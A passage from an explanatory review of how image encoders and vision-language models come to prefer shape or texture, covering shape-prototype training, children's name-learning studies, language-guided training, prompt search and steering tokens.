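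3. Training pulls the embedding of each full photograph towards the prototype for its own silhouette and away from the other prototypes. The loss has the same form as SimCLR's, with prototypes as the candidates. The usual matching of two altered copies continues alongside it.

A silhouette has no colour or inner texture, so the photograph can match it only through features that correlate with the outline. Texture could serve instead of the outline itself, since fur predicts a dog-shaped silhouette fairly well.

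Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on 100 ImageNet classes and put a linear classifier on each frozen encoder. On the cue-conflict test, the encoder trained with shape prototypes was the only one with a shape bias above 0.5. Its accuracy depended on how long it trained.

| Training | Accuracy after 100 passes | Accuracy after 400 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR | 65.1% | 77.2% |
| MoCo v2 | 61.7% | 77.0% |
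| Shape prototypes | 70.2% | 71.8% |
| Shape prototypes for 100 passes, then MoCo v2 | – | 78.0% |

Shape prototypes helped early in training but hurt later. Li and colleagues traced this to the clusters, which at first moved closer to the true categories and then drifted away from them, grouping objects with similar outlines regardless of kind. Using the prototypes for only the first 100 training passes kept the early gain without hurting the final result.

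The paper's discussion of shape bias gives no score for this warm-up version, and the texture preference could have returned during the 300 passes of ordinary contrastive training. The prototypes seem to have improved the encoders' use of outlines as well as weakening their reliance on texture. Encoders trained for 400 passes with the prototypes, then trained further to label every pixel of street scenes, scored 68.3 on a measure of overlap with the true regions, against 63.1 for MoCo v2. The encoders trained with prototypes also had higher average accuracy on 17 sets of unusual images.

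The method needs silhouettes, and the networks that cut out the main object usually learn from outlines that people drew, so the encoder may depend indirectly on human labels. Li and colleagues also tested only a small network on a limited set of images.

### Teaching the preference with words

Neither method can help once an encoder is frozen, so the next place to intervene is the part of the system that learns words. Teaching at this stage can work in children. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002), 17-month-olds played with unfamiliar objects over nine weeks and heard names for them. Objects with the same name had similar shapes. The children came to expect that only objects of similar shape share a name, and they began to learn new object names much faster.

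They had learned which objects the taught names covered, and had also formed an overhypothesis that they could apply to a name they had just met. Zuniga-Montanez and Krott (2025), in *Late talkers can generalise trained labels by object shape similarities*, did not find this extension to new names. They randomly assigned 14 children with delayed vocabularies, aged about 2.7 years on average, to two groups. One group learned that objects of similar shape have the same name, and the other learned real words with no emphasis on shape. After seven sessions, the first group extended the trained names by shape, a large effect (*d* = 1.28), but did not extend unfamiliar names that way. The control group extended all names at random. The training did not increase the number of words the children said.

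The two studies differ in the children's age and language development, and probably in the amount of practice, so it is unclear why their outcomes differed. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* doesn't test whether such teaching would work on a fixed image encoder, because the visual part of Feinman and Lake's small network was trained along with the names.

In principle it could, if the learner acquires one weighting that all its words share. Take the invented encoder whose embeddings have a shape part of length 1 and a colour part of length 2, and let the learner multiply the colour part of every embedding by a number *w*. Then

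similarity of a red bowl to a red cup = 4*w*² / (1 + 4*w*²)

similarity of a blue cup to a red cup = 1 / (1 + 4*w*²)

With *w* = 1 the learner still extends "dax" by colour. It switches to shape when *w* falls below 0.5, and at *w* = 0.4 the figures are 0.39 and 0.61.

The learner could find a suitable *w* by comparing the members within each of a few taught categories. If cups, bowls and spoons each come in several colours, the members of a category differ along the colour directions and agree along the shape directions, so the learner shrinks the colour directions. It could then extend a new word by shape after a single example, whereas the prototype learner needed more than four colours for each word. A learner with a separate classifier for each word would behave more like the late talkers, because it could learn to ignore colour for "cup" but would start again at *w* = 1 for the next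 new word.

Learning to weight shape over colour has three requirements. Shape has to be decodable from the embeddings, as it is to some degree in every encoder that the earlier tests covered. Colour has to vary along the same directions for all objects, or a weighting learned on cups would not carry over to a new object such as a dax. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* gives some support for this by reporting separate shape and colour directions, but these are in the early layers, and a word learner usually receives the last. Finally, the objects within each taught category have to vary in colour, because a learner cannot tell from ten red cups which part of the embedding to shrink.

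Such a weighting adds no information to the embedding, so it only increases the influence of shape relative to colour. At *w* = 0.4, it also makes a learner that hears "red" for one red cup extend the word to a blue cup before a red bowl. Children avoid this error by treating adjectives differently from nouns, so the learner would need at least two weightings and a way to choose between them. Vera's adapters and the linear projection in CVCL could hold a shared weighting, but neither study tested whether they had learned one.

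### Language in the encoder's training

Training an encoder with language doesn't reliably produce a preference for shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP's ViT-L/14 chose shape about 60% of the time on the cue-conflict images, while a ResNet-50 trained by the same method chose it 21% of the time, slightly less often than a ResNet-50 trained on labels (22%). The preference is also easy to undo. After further training on ImageNet's labels, a ViT-L/14's rate of choosing shape fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. It still named one of the two cues about as often as before (82.8% against 83.8%), so its answers had moved from shape to texture.

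Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, added language to ordinary training on labels in two ways. Explicit guidance uses a frozen language model to embed a written description of each class, and then trains the image encoder so that images of classes with similar descriptions have similar embeddings:

loss = classification loss + λ × average of (image similarity − text similarity)²

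where the average runs over all pairs of images in a batch. Implicit guidance inserts a frozen block from a language model between the image encoder and the classifier and adds no new loss.

Both kinds moved ResNet-18s towards shape on conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, although Gowda and colleagues show the size of the shift only in a chart. In both cases, the networks also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers replaced the photographs' textures. The networks may have used shape better or been less affected by texture, and the tests don't separate the two.

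| Accuracy on ordinary images | No guidance | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 58.7% | 65.6% | 60.0% |

Explicit guidance cost no accuracy on any of the three sets, while implicit guidance cost up to three points on two of them.

Gowda and colleagues' own control suggests that the meaning of the descriptions, which they credit for the gains, is only part of the cause. On a test where hair colour was a misleading clue to a person's gender, explicit guidance raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.1%, and guidance from a language model with random weights raised it to 67.3%. More than half of the gain on that test therefore came from the added constraint, not from the language model's training. On CIFAR-10, however, random weights lowered accuracy. The method also needs a class label for every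 image, so it doesn't apply directly to self-supervised training.

### Prompting a finished model

A user can tell a vision-language model which cue to attend to. Gavrikov and colleagues showed the cue-conflict images to such models with the 16 class names and asked which option best described the image. Of the 19 models that followed the instructions, 12 chose shape more often than CLIP's ViT-L/14, the encoder that many of them use, which chose it 60% of the time. The highest rate among the models was 73.8%, compared with 96% for people.

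This suggests that the language model adds some preference for shape, but the comparison with each model's own encoder is less clear. Of the 11 models compared, five chose shape more often than their encoder did and six less often. Four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and they ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher. All 11 models named one of the two cues less often than their encoders did.

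LLaVA v1.5 is close to a language learner built on a frozen encoder. Its first training stage trains only the small network between the encoder and the language model. After that stage, the model's captions followed shape 61.8% of the time, compared with about 60% for the encoder alone. After a second stage, which also trained the language model, the figure was 61.4%. Learning to connect words to the embeddings therefore barely changed the encoder's preference for shape.

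Prompts moved the choices further, mostly towards texture. Gavrikov and colleagues used an automatic search to find wordings that raised or lowered shape bias. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68% with a neutral question, and the wordings found by the search raised it to 72% or lowered it to 49%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the prompts shifted answers from one cue to the other without helping the model recognise either. The search used the test images themselves, so these figures show what is possible, not what a user could expect. Instructions had a similarly limited effect on people, who still chose shape about 70% of the time when told to go by texture.

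Altering the image had much stronger effects. Heavy noise, which destroys texture, raised another model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, from 59% to 89.5% shape choices. Shuffling small tiles of the image, which destroys shape, lowered it to 8.4%. Strong alterations also made the models less accurate overall.

### Steering the frozen encoder

A prompt can only select among the cues that reach the language model. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit with seven conflicts in which different parts or properties of one image showed different objects. None set shape against texture. The closest was between the low frequencies (coarse structure) of one object and the high frequencies (fine detail) of another. People followed the low frequencies 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0%.

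Optimised prompts made the four main models follow the left or right half of an image, or a word written over an object, at least 96% of the time. The prompts raised low-frequency choices to only 57–68% and barely changed choices between colour channels. Linear probes on the models' internal layers suggest why. At their best layer, the probes identified the halves and the written words almost perfectly, but their accuracy was at most 72% for the two frequency bands and 49% for the colour channels.

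Examples in the prompt were even less useful, which matters for learning words from a few pictures. Each model received five solved examples that all followed one cue. The examples either changed little or pushed the model in the same direction whichever cue they illustrated. When the examples followed the written word, the models named the rule in 74 to 100% of cases when asked to explain them, but applied it in only 3 to 35%.

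The researchers then trained 32 steering tokens, extra vectors that enter the frozen encoder alongside the image patches. The patches can draw on these tokens, so the same image produces different embeddings. The tokens also act like a learned prompt for the language model. With them, two models followed low frequencies about 99% of the time and high frequencies 87 to 99% of the time. Steering by colour was much less successful, with tokens for the green channel working partly and those for red and blue changing little.

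Steering could also reduce accuracy. On the hardest cues, such as the colour channels, one model named objects that were not in the image in 12 to 64% of its answers. A stronger penalty for such answers cut this to about 5 or 6%, but also weakened the steering.

This suggests a way for a word learner to get around a frozen encoder's inability to respond to a name. One set of tokens could favour shape when the new word is a noun, and another could favour colour when it is an adjective. But each set took a lot of training, up to 10,000 steps of 32 images, or 320,000 images, all with the right answer supplied.
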